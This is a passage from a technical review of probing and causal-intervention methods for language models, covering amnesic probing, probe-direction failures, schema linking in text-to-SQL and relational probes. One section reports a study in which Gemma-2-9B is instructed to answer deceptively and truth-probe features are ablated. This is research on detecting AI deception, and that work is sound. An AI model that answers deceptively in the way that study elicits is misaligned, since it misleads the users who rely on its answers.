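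"Amnesic Probing" applied INLP to BERT's final vectors and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, it removed the same number of random directions. Before any edit, accuracy was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
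| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can decode where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much removal hurt performance, though six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

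In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it could mostly copy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. The random controls scored 57.5% and 57.3%. Phrase boundaries therefore seem to matter a little when BERT has to infer a word from context. Because the usefulness of information can vary by task, a claim that a model doesn't use some information has to specify the task.

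A claim about whether a model uses a property also has to specify the layer. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech information (12 tags) from earlier layers, then probed the layers above. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it, and probe accuracy came within 6 to 13 points of its usual level. INLP deletes only what a linear probe can detect, and later layers can rebuild the property from what remains.

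### When removal takes too much

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. Removing that many would hurt any model's performance, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful.

As a second control for this problem, Elazar and colleagues added the correct labels back to the edited vectors and retrained the output layer. If the edit had deleted only the labels, this should have restored the original accuracy. Accuracy recovered fully or almost fully for five of the properties, but it reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the edit must have removed other information too.

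*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with gentler methods. *Mean projection* removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for the others. *LEACE* also removes about one direction per label, and provably leaves no linear information about the property. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

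| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7%, 4.7% | 79.5%, 94.0% | 86.8%, 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6%, 4.9% | 65.4%, 93.9% | 71.0%, 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0%, 90.2% | 86.9%, 94.1% | 90.2%, 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the real ones in two of the three tests. With the gentler methods, removing the property always did more harm than the control. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 points in the original experiment.

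### Why an accurate probe can find the wrong direction

Training a probe finds a direction that predicts the property, but the model may use a different direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how large the difference can be for probes that predict a number.

They probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. The prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next token was the digit for the decade. To test a direction *v*, they took the vectors for two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and gave the first person's vector the second person's value along *v*:

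$$a' = a_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot a_{\text{source}} - v \cdot a_{\text{base}})\, v$$

If the model uses *v* to represent birth year, its answer should move from the 1920s towards the 1980s. The intervention error is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the model's new answer and the second person's decade.

| Direction | Probe error on its training data | Intervention error |
|---|---|---|
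| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Regularised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Trained on intervention outcomes | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The unregularised probe predicted birth years best, but editing along its direction had no effect on the model's answers. The error was 13.7, the same as with no edit. Even the best direction gave only partial control, reducing the error to 6.4, or a typical miss of about 2.5 decades compared with 3.7 decades for no edit.

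The reason for the failure lies in how regression assigns weights. Emneby and colleagues describe the model's vectors by their principal components, which are directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. This makes it possible to find each weight separately. Let $z_j$ be the coordinate of person *j* along one component and $f_j$ the person's birth year, both shifted to have a mean of zero. The regularised probe, known as *ridge regression*, chooses the weight *w* that minimises

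$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\,(\lambda + \sum_j z_j^2) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing both sides by the number of people, *n*, turns the sums into a variance and a covariance, so that

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma_z^2 + \lambda / n}$$

where $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance along the component. Without regularisation, λ is zero and the weight is just the covariance divided by the variance.

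Now take a component that has nothing to do with birth year. Its true covariance with birth year is zero, but in a sample of *n* people the measured covariance will typically be about $\sigma_z \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$ by chance. The unregularised weight is then about

$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z \sqrt{n}}$$

so the less the vectors vary along an irrelevant component, the *more* weight the component gets.

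An invented example shows the size of the effect. Emneby and colleagues scaled birth years to a standard deviation of 1, and their best penalty was λ = 10,000, so λ/*n* is 1.25. Suppose one component is useful and another is irrelevant and barely varies:

| | Useful component | Irrelevant component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with birth year | 1 | 0.00011, by chance |
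| Weight without regularisation | 0.25 | 1.1 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.00009 |

Without regularisation, the irrelevant component gets more than four times the weight of the useful one. It barely affects the predictions because its coordinate is only about 0.01, which adds about 0.01 when multiplied by a weight of 1.1. But it dominates the probe's *direction*, so an edit along that direction mostly changes numbers that the model does not use. In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 components had covariances with birth year small enough to be due to chance.

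Testing on held-out data would have revealed the problem in Llama. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 in testing, while the regularised probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. But in their other experiment, on a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the unregularised probe was about ten times better than the regularised one on held-out data, yet the direction it found had practically no effect on the output. Good performance on held-out data therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses the direction a probe finds.

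The regularised probe also had some help, because Emneby and colleagues chose λ by its intervention error. Stronger penalties made the interventions worse again.

### Does the T5 probe have this problem?

Unlike the unregularised probe, the T5 probe predicts labels instead of a number and has an L2 penalty (C = 1.0), the same kind as in ridge regression. Emneby and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover logistic probes.

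The T5 probe's penalty per example, which corresponds to λ/*n*, was estimated earlier at about 0.000005, compared with 1.25 for the best Llama probe. This is only a rough comparison, because the vectors may have different scales and the logistic loss has a different shape. But the T5 probe's penalty may well be too weak to suppress irrelevant components that barely vary. On the other hand, more training data makes chance covariances smaller, and a probe that relies on covariances that don't recur in new databases will score lower when tested on them.

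Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that C matters for logistic probes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, they trained probes for truthfulness at several values of C and listed the 30 features each probe weighted most heavily. They measured each list's overlap with the list from an unregularised probe, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.62 at C = 1.0, the T5 probe's setting, but only 0.07 at C = 0.01. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every value of C. Probes with nearly the same score can therefore rely on very different features, so the T5 probe's F1 scores can't show whether the decoder uses the direction the probe found.

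Adding a probe's direction to a model can also change its output without having the intended effect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to improve a model's answers by adding a vector to its internal vectors, testing the weight vector of a probe for correct answers and six alternatives. All the edits changed the output, but none improved the answers, though the evaluations were small.

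### Features that move the answer

Tiwari and colleagues' main experiment compared the features that a truth probe weights heavily with those that affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. A sparse autoencoder then split the model's layer-20 vector *h* into 16,384 features, each with a direction $d_i$ and an activation $f_i$, so that the probe's score became approximately

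$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

One ranking ordered the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. A second ordered them by how strongly a small change in $f_i$ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give less than one.

They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers flipped:

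| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest effect on the answer by the second ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers.

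The paper's title overstates this result. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use information along it. The problem comes from judging features by alignment alone, which ignores how active they are. Removing a perfectly aligned feature does nothing if it is never active. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, removing 16 features had almost as much effect as removing the whole direction.

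On held-out statements, the gap between the shared features and those that only the probe weighted heavily was also smaller, at 12.2% compared with 8.5%. The flips didn't make the model honest. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

### Information that matters but is hard to decode

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports the reverse mismatch in a vision transformer that counts objects. This kind of model divides an image into patches and has one vector for each patch, plus a summary vector, called CLS, from which it makes the final prediction.

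Huang and Chang took an image with two objects, made a copy with one object removed, and ran the model on both. When they copied the remaining object's vector from the two-object run into the one-object run, the predicted count changed from 1 to 2, even though that object looked the same in both images. This happened only in the middle layers, so the object's vector there must have contained some information about the total count. Yet a linear probe could not accurately predict the count from such vectors.

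| Vector | Linear probe | Effect of copying it |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Weak | Changes the count |
| Object, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | About 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | About 90% or higher | Changes the count |

The probe's test was harder because it required choosing between ten possible counts, while the copied vector only had to push the prediction from 1 to 2. Rough information could be enough to do the second but not the first. In support of this explanation, when Huang and Chang copied vectors from a four-object image into a one-object run, the prediction rose to 2 or 3 but never reached 4.

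The object vectors in the last layer don't affect the output because the classifier receives only the CLS vector and no later layer can pass on what the others contain. In T5, by contrast, the decoder can attend to every final encoder vector, so information about a foreign key in any of them could at least reach the output.

On T5's middle-layer vectors, the probe's F1 for two columns in the same table was only 0.63, but the parser might still make good use of whatever information about tables those vectors contain.

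### How reliable are the edits themselves?

An edit can fail by leaving some of the property in place or by changing other properties. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both kinds of failure with separate *validation probes*, trained on data that was not used to design the edit.

The test case is a sentence such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The right verb depends on the grammatical number of "boy", not "keys", so a good edit changes the encoded number of "boy" and leaves that of "keys" unchanged.

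*Completeness* measures whether the target property changed as intended. For a swap from singular to plural, it is simply the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" after the edit. For a removal, the ideal is a probe that can't tell, so with two possible values

$$C_{\text{removal}} = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert$$

where *p* is the probability that the probe gives to either value. *Selectivity* compares the validation probe's probabilities for the other property before and after the edit:

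$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{TV}(P_{\text{after}}, P_{\text{before}})}{m}$$

TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and *m* is the largest value it could take. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, by analogy with F1:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so its reliability is low.

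Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT's last layer. These are the best results for four of them:

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers. INLP deletes the directions they find, while AlterRep moves the vector along those directions to the opposite side of the classifier's boundary. Their results probably differ because BERT's training text contained plural subjects but no subjects without number. The validation probes weren't trained on vectors with number removed either, so their predictions for these vectors may be confident but meaningless, which would make removal look less complete than it is. In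 layers 1 to 9, the non-linear swaps were more reliable than AlterRep, but no method was reliable in every layer.

These scores also depend on probes. If the validation probe detects a correlate that the model does not use, an edit could get a perfect completeness score without changing anything the model uses.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, report the same three scores for a method that designs its edits without a probe. It moves the vector in the direction that raises the model's score for the desired word and lowers it for the original one. In the last layer, one step is

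$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{source}})$$

where the two *w* vectors are the output layer's weights for those words and α is the step size. On sentences from the same source, reliability was 0.87 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.89 for the much smaller Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep.

This kind of edit is a good way to control a model but a poor test of whether the model uses a property, because it pushes directly towards the desired word. The output will change whether or not the model normally uses that property to choose the word. An edit that pushed the T5 parser towards a particular column name would have the same flaw. A test of whether the parser uses the foreign-key relation needs an edit direction that comes from something other than the desired output.

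### A test for foreign keys

The T5 probe itself can supply such a direction. No published experiment has used it this way, but the design is simple. It needs a schema in which the parser could easily choose the wrong column for a join, with names that don't give the answer away by repetition. The music database could be changed like this:

| Table | Columns |
|---|---|
| singer | singer_id, name, country, age |
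| venue | venue_id, name, city |
| concert | concert_id, name, year, performer, host |

Here concert.performer is a foreign key to singer.singer_id, and concert.host is a foreign key to venue.venue_id. To list the singers who had a concert in 2014, the parser has to join singer.singer_id to concert.performer. Joining singer.singer_id to concert.host instead would be the most informative mistake.

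**Finding the direction.** The probe's input contains the product of two column vectors, so there isn't one direction for "foreign key" that applies to every pair. But if the target column is fixed, the score becomes linear in the other column. Let *x* be the vector for the possible foreign key and *y* the vector for singer.singer_id. The probe's score for "foreign key" minus its score for "no relation" is

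$$s(x, y) = (w_1 + w_3 * y) \cdot x + w_2 \cdot y + b$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the differences between the two labels' weights for the three parts of the input. The direction to edit is therefore $u = w_1 + w_3 * y$. The part $w_1$ reflects whether a column looks like a foreign key in general, which should be about equally true of "performer" and "host". The part $w_3 * y$ reflects whether the column fits this particular target, so the comparison mainly tests whether the decoder uses that fit.

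**Making the edit.** Let *x* now be the vector for "performer" and *z* the vector for "host". A swap exchanges their values along *u*:

$$x' = x + \frac{u \cdot z - u \cdot x}{u \cdot u}\, u, \qquad z' = z + \frac{u \cdot x - u \cdot z}{u \cdot u}\, u$$

The probe should now predict that "host" points to the singer table and "performer" doesn't. Removal would instead give both columns the average of the two values, which is less artificial than setting both to zero. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) combines removal and swapping in a similar way to test whether language models use the direction of cause and effect that a probe decodes.

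The probe receives one pooled vector per column, but the decoder receives a vector for every token. If the probe averages a column's token vectors, adding the same correction to each one changes the average by that correction. The edit should come after the last encoder layer, so that no other encoder layer can restore the information.

The control edits should move each column vector by the same distance as the real edit, along perhaps 100 random directions. Swapping values along a random direction would barely change the vector, because in a space with 1,024 dimensions such a direction typically accounts for only about a thousandth of the vector's squared length.

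Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, used a control of this kind. They removed a direction that separates text from images in a model trained on both, and measured how much accuracy fell on text-only spatial and logical tasks. It fell 15.2 points more on the spatial tasks. When they instead removed random directions, matched for the amount removed, the difference was −1.9 points, so the size of the edit couldn't explain the result.

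The foreign-key test also needs a check that the swap hasn't exchanged the columns' *names*. If the vector for "performer" now led the decoder to write "host", the parser would produce the expected wrong join even if it didn't use the foreign-key information. For example, when asked for the performer of every concert in 2014, which needs the column but no join, the edited parser should still write "performer".

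Finally, the researchers should use probes trained on other databases to confirm that the relation has changed while the columns' types and tables haven't. They should also try several values of C and choose one using databases that they leave out of the final result.

**Counting wrong joins.** The test should use only questions that the parser answers correctly without an edit, and the parser should write each whole query itself. The main count is how often it joins singer.singer_id to concert.host after the edit. Other wrong joins and invalid queries belong in separate counts, because general damage could also cause them.

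| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The swap produces the predicted wrong join far more often than random edits, and the names stay intact | The decoder uses the decoded relation |
| The swap and the random edits produce similar errors | The edits damage the vectors in general |
| A new probe finds the swapped relation, but the joins stay correct | The decoder doesn't rely on this direction, and may match the names itself |
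| A new probe still finds the original relation | The edit was incomplete, so the test is inconclusive |

Suppose the swap produced the predicted wrong join in 20% of 200 queries and the random edits did so in 5%. If the queries were independent, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. Repeated foreign keys would widen this margin, as they do for the F1 scores, so the test would need many different schemas.

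If the joins stayed correct, the target column, singer.singer_id, would need the same test before anyone could conclude that the decoder doesn't use the relation. That column's vector may also encode which column points to it, and the decoder could get the relation from there.

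## Do the findings carry over to decoder-only models?

In T5's encoder, every token can attend to every other token in the line. Most current language models are *decoder-only*, meaning that a single stack of layers processes the prompt and generates the answer, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A token's vector in such a model can't draw on later text, so what a probe finds depends on the order of the prompt and on which token's vector the probe reads.

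### What a column's vector can contain

In a decoder-only model, the vector at position *i* depends only on the tokens up to that position:

$$h_i = f(t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

Suppose the prompt lists the music database first and then asks for the name of every singer from France with a concert in 2014. The vector for "country" would be the same for any other question, because the question comes after it. That vector can record that the column stores countries, but not that this question needs the column. The vector for "France" can record its link to "country", because the whole schema comes before it.

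A probe that reads both vectors could therefore still find this link, but it could not find some others. The question begins "Show the name of every singer", so the model processes "name" before "singer". At that point, nothing it has processed indicates whether the person wants singer.name or concert.name. The two column vectors don't help either, because they come before the question and can't reflect it. If the question comes first, the vector for singer.name can reflect all of it.

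| Pair | Vector that can contain the relation, schema first | Vector that can contain the relation, question first |
|---|---|---|
| "France" and country | "France" | country |
| "name" and singer.name | Neither | singer.name |
| concert.singer_id and singer.singer_id | concert.singer_id | concert.singer_id |
| Table singer and country | country | country |

Of the two columns the foreign key links, only the one that comes second can record the connection. If the concert table came first, that would be singer.singer_id. Table order could also become a surface cue for the key's direction if foreign keys usually came after the columns they point to.

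Many recent systems describe the database with SQL's CREATE TABLE statements, which usually declare foreign keys after the columns. In a decoder-only model, the vector for a column's first mention can't reflect the declaration, which comes later. A probe that reads this vector tests whether the model inferred the key from the names and the earlier text. If the probe reads a later mention instead, the model may have copied the key from the declaration.

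### Repeating the columns after the question

Glass, Eyceoz and colleagues (2025), in *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, get around the one-directional attention by listing every column again at the end of the prompt. For the music database, the input would look roughly like this:

```
CREATE TABLE singer ( ... );
CREATE TABLE concert ( ... );
To answer: Show the name of every singer from France with a concert in 2014.
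We need columns:
« singer singer_id »
« singer name »
« singer country »
...
```

The closing mark after each column comes after the full schema, the question and the column's name, so its vector can reflect all three. The method joins the final-layer vectors of the opening and closing marks and applies a linear layer to predict whether the query needs the column:

$$P(\text{relevant}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot [h_{«};\, h_{»}]\big)$$

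A second version predicts the column's role in the query, with a separate probability for each of five roles. In the music example, singer.name is selected, country and year are used in conditions, and both singer_id columns belong to the join. The prediction doesn't pair up the columns, so if a query had several joins, the "join" labels alone wouldn't show which columns go together.

The labels come from parsing the correct SQL query, so they differ from RAT-SQL's name matches. They also differ from the schema links that Lei and colleagues had students correct by hand. Glass and colleagues found such differences in 4,816 of Spider's 7,000 training examples, mostly because the hand-corrected links left out columns that a join needs but the question doesn't mention.

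They compared their linker with several others, including a model fine-tuned to write out the relevant columns as text, and RESDSQL, an earlier linker built on a bidirectional encoder. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision and recall over all thresholds. BIRD is a newer benchmark with larger databases and messier data.

| Linker | Spider | Spider-Syn | BIRD |
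|---|---|---|---|
| Writes out the columns | 78.7 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| RESDSQL | 96.5 | 91.3 | – |
| Linear layer on repeated columns | 98.5 | 93.5 | 93.8 |

The first row looks worse than it should because a model that writes out a list doesn't give a probability for each column. Glass and colleagues had to estimate these probabilities by sampling many lists and counting how often each column appeared. On a measure that uses a single threshold and favours recall, the gap on Spider was only 1.3 points (97.2 versus 98.5).

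Song, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *JOLT-SQL*, measured the effect of one-directional attention more directly. Their prompt puts the question first and a marker after each column, and a linear layer predicts the column's relevance from the marker's vector. With ordinary attention, the marker after singer.name can reflect the question but not the concert table, which comes later. They changed the attention so that schema tokens could also attend to later schema tokens. Without this change, the area under the curve fell from 98.7 to 95.4 on Spider and from 94.3 to 88.0 on BIRD. They trained the model separately for each version, and training with ordinary attention did not fully make up for the missing context.

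### Predicting links and explaining the model

Like Shao and Nakashole's probe, these systems use a linear layer, but they are detectors, not probes of a frozen model. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder together with the linear layer, so the high scores aren't evidence about the original model.

For a detector, that isn't a flaw. Its purpose is to predict links, and it doesn't matter whether the model, the training or the linear layer did the work. A probe is supposed to explain what the model represents, so more of the objections apply to it:

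| Objection | When the aim is prediction | When the aim is explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The score depends on shared spelling | Matters if users or new databases use other words | Matters |
| The classifier works out the relation itself | Doesn't matter | Matters |
| The model doesn't use the information | Doesn't matter | Matters for claims about how the model works |
| The test has an unrealistic mix of pairs | Matters, because precision falls in use | Matters less |
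| The labels come from string matching | Matters, because the links may be wrong | Matters |

Relying on shared spelling causes practical problems. When Glass and colleagues gave a SQL generator only the columns their linker selected, 81.2% of its queries returned the right result on Spider and 73.1% on Spider-Syn, where the questions use synonyms. With the correct columns, the figures were 84.0% and 82.3%, so most of the drop on synonyms came from the linker.

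F1 can also be the wrong score for a detector. If the linker drops a column that the query needs, the SQL generator can rarely recover it, but it can ignore an unnecessary one. Glass and colleagues therefore used a version of F1 that gives recall more weight:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A hypothetical linker with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90 has an F1 of 0.92, while one with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.99 has an F1 of 0.66. With β = 6, which gives recall more weight, the second linker scores higher, at 0.96 to 0.90. Glass and colleagues varied their linker's threshold and compared F1 and $F_6$ with the accuracy of the resulting queries. Over four versions of Spider, the average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.91 for $F_6$ and −0.62 for F1, so choosing the threshold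 by F1 would have tended to make the queries less accurate.

Hidden vectors can also help predict mistakes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* that a fine-tuned schema linker assigned probabilities near 1 to its output whether the output was right or wrong. They instead used the linker's hidden layers to detect the token where it goes wrong, so that the system can stop or ask the user. The detector is useful even if nobody knows what it responds to.

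### How current systems link schemas

Most of the text-to-SQL systems from 2025 and 2026 considered here don't read the model's vectors at all. They prompt a language model and use the text it writes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEye-SQL*, combine three methods without any fine-tuning:

1. They ask the model to list the relevant tables and columns.
2. They have it write a draft query and extract the tables and columns that the draft uses.
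3. They search the database for values similar to words in the question, and add the columns that contain close matches.

The system keeps everything that any of the three methods finds, then checks that the selected tables can be joined. It reaches 73.5% execution accuracy on BIRD's development set. *LLM-Based SQL Generation* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) also extracts links from draft queries, using drafts from several models. In *AutoLink* (2025), a language-model agent explores the database step by step and never receives the full schema. Unlike these prompting methods, *CHS-SQL* (Yang and Xu, 2026) fine-tunes small models to write out the relevant tables and columns.

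Yang, Chang and Chen's prompt lists the foreign keys as text, and the CREATE TABLE format of Glass and colleagues includes them too. Unlike T5, which had to infer the keys from a plain line of input, these models can read them in the prompt. A probe for foreign keys would therefore need a prompt without the declarations. Otherwise, a high F1 could just mean that the model had copied them.

A broad literature search in December 2026 found no linear probe of schema relations in the frozen vectors of a decoder-only model. It did not include a separate search for foreign keys or other relations within a schema, so such a probe may exist.

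The closest match, *AttnLink* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses attention weights instead of vectors. It gives an unmodified model the schema, the question and a list of all columns, instructs it to copy one relevant column, and stops it before it writes anything. The attention from the last token of the prompt to each listed column is that column's score. *AttnLink* uses a single attention head, chosen with 400 labelled examples from BIRD.

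The table shows the results as *mean average precision*, which is 100 if every needed column ranks above all the unneeded ones. The first row uses an embedding model that encodes the question and each column independently. The other rows use Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters.

| Method | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of separate embeddings | 78.8 | 49.1 |
| Attention in the unmodified model | 92.3 | 79.8 |
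| The same, with a different instruction | 34.7 | 25.6 |
| Attention after fine-tuning | 99.2 | 96.0 |

The second row is evidence that a model without special training distinguishes relevant columns from irrelevant ones. The same head was best on all three benchmarks that Song and colleagues tried, and it remained best when they shuffled the columns.

The third row shows how much the result depends on what the model is about to write. When the instruction was to identify the relevant columns and briefly explain them, the same head became almost useless. Song and colleagues didn't choose a new head for this instruction, and another might have done better. But a researcher who tried only this instruction could easily have concluded that the model lacked the information.

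Ranking columns by the model's attention can compete with prompting. On BIRD, the fine-tuned version of the attention method kept every needed column for 98.1% of questions, with a precision of 42%. AutoLink, using the same base model, did so for 98.4%, with a precision of 12%. The attention method took 32 milliseconds per question, and AutoLink took about four seconds. But the attention method only ranks columns by relevance to a question, so it provides no evidence about how the model represents relations between columns.

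### The Polar Probe

The fullest recent test of relations between items comes from outside database research. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) described small networks of relations to a language model, in statements such as "James is the dad of Joseph", and tried to recover the networks from the model's vectors. They used five kinds of network: the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, social interactions, family trees and metro maps.

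The Polar Probe learns a matrix *B* that maps each vector into a smaller space, and one direction $p_r$ for each type of relation. For entities *i* and *j*, it computes

$$\delta_{ij} = B(h_i - h_j), \qquad \text{distance} = \lVert \delta_{ij} \rVert, \qquad \text{match with } r = \frac{\delta_{ij} \cdot p_r}{\lVert \delta_{ij} \rVert\, \lVert p_r \rVert}$$

A short distance means that the two entities are directly related, and the direction from one to the other shows the type of relation.

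Diego-Simón and colleagues described each network in many ways, with the sentences in random order. They also varied which entity came first, so "James is the dad of Joseph" could become "Joseph is the son of James". Word order therefore wasn't a surface cue to the structure.

Second, they added a list of all the entities after the description, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and probed only the names in that list. Related entities tend to be close together in the description, and the list removes this cue because its order is fixed. The list also solves the problem of one-directional attention, since every name in it comes after the description.

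For each kind of network, they trained the probe on 30 networks with 20 descriptions each and tested it on 50 new ones. They measured the rank correlation between the probe's output and the true structure, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation peaked at about 0.8 for whether a relation exists and at 0.5 to 0.7 for its type, both around layers 12 to 15 of 32. When the model had random weights, the correlation stayed near zero in every layer.

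This result is cleaner than the T5 probe's. A probe could get most of the 0.284 accuracy on random-weight T5 from the types of the nodes, but here all the entities in a network are of the same general type. Still, relation types in family trees were already fairly easy to decode in the early layers, which Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute to gendered names. A probe that detects that "James" is a male name can rule out "mother" without any information about the family.

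The scores fell as the networks grew. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the score for relation type by more than half. An average Spider database has about 28 columns, far more than these networks have entities, so the method may not work on a whole schema.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested the probe on words absent from its training data. Scores fell slightly with new phrasings of the relations, such as "rightward of" for "to the right of", and much more with new entity names, though even then they stayed well above the random baseline. The probe must therefore rely partly on particular names, so a schema probe should also be tested on unfamiliar column names.

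### Does steering show that the model uses the structure?

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Diego-Simón and colleagues asked it questions such as which variable is immediately greater than *y*. They mapped a relation's direction back into the model's own space and added it to the vector of the correct answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha s v, \qquad v = B^{+} p_r$$

Here α is the strength of the edit, and *s* is +1 or −1. In the middle layers, the positive edit made the correct answer more likely and the negative edit made it less likely. General damage to the vector wouldn't explain these opposite effects. But the experiment didn't compare the edits with edits of the same size in random directions, which would show how specific the effect is.

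Another possible explanation is that, because the edit changes the correct entity's vector, the positive direction might just make that entity more prominent, whatever its relation to *y*. A more convincing test would be to edit the vector of a *wrong* entity so that it takes the correct one's place in the structure, and check whether the model then names that wrong entity.

When the probe was worse at decoding relation types, the model tended to give the correct answer a lower score. Errors about whether a relation exists showed no such pattern, although the probe decoded existence better than type. As in the amnesic-probing experiments, the information that is easiest to decode isn't necessarily what matters most for the output.

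### Why foreign keys don't fit the polar code

The Polar Probe can't represent every set of database relations. Suppose that a second table, "album", also has a foreign key to singer.singer_id. Let *x* and *z* be the two foreign-key columns and *y* their shared target. If both pairs match the foreign-key direction *p* exactly, then

$$B(x - y) = a\,p, \qquad B(z - y) = c\,p$$

for some positive numbers *a* and *c*. With *p* of length 1, the two foreign-key columns are $|a - c|$ apart, which is always less than the larger of *a* and *c*. So they are closer to each other than one of them is to its own target. But in the schema, each is one step from the target and two steps from the other, if nothing else connects them. The probe can't get both the distances and the directions right.

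This situation is common. In a schema with five tables and nine foreign keys that all point to primary keys, some of the foreign keys must share a target. The "same table" relation is symmetric, but the direction from *x* to *y* is always the opposite of the direction from *y* to *x*, so no single direction can represent it. Diego-Simón and colleagues had the same problem with siblings and gave that relation no direction.

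A perfect fit may not be necessary, since the probe recovered part of the structure of family trees and metro maps, which also violate the polar code. But a low score on foreign keys could reflect the probe's geometry rather than what the model represents. The bilinear probe described earlier doesn't have this limitation.

### Predicting the model's own answer

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, asked whether a vector computed *before* a question can already contain its answer in linear form. Take the sentence "Yesterday, we watched a movie" and a question about its tense. If *s* is the sentence and *q* the question, they look for weights such that

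$$P(\text{answer} \mid s, q) \approx \text{softmax}\big(W_q\, h(s) + b_q\big)$$

The left side is the probability the model assigns to each answer when it receives the question. The right side uses only the vector for the sentence, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They call this property *relational linearity* because the question acts as a relation between the sentence and its answer.

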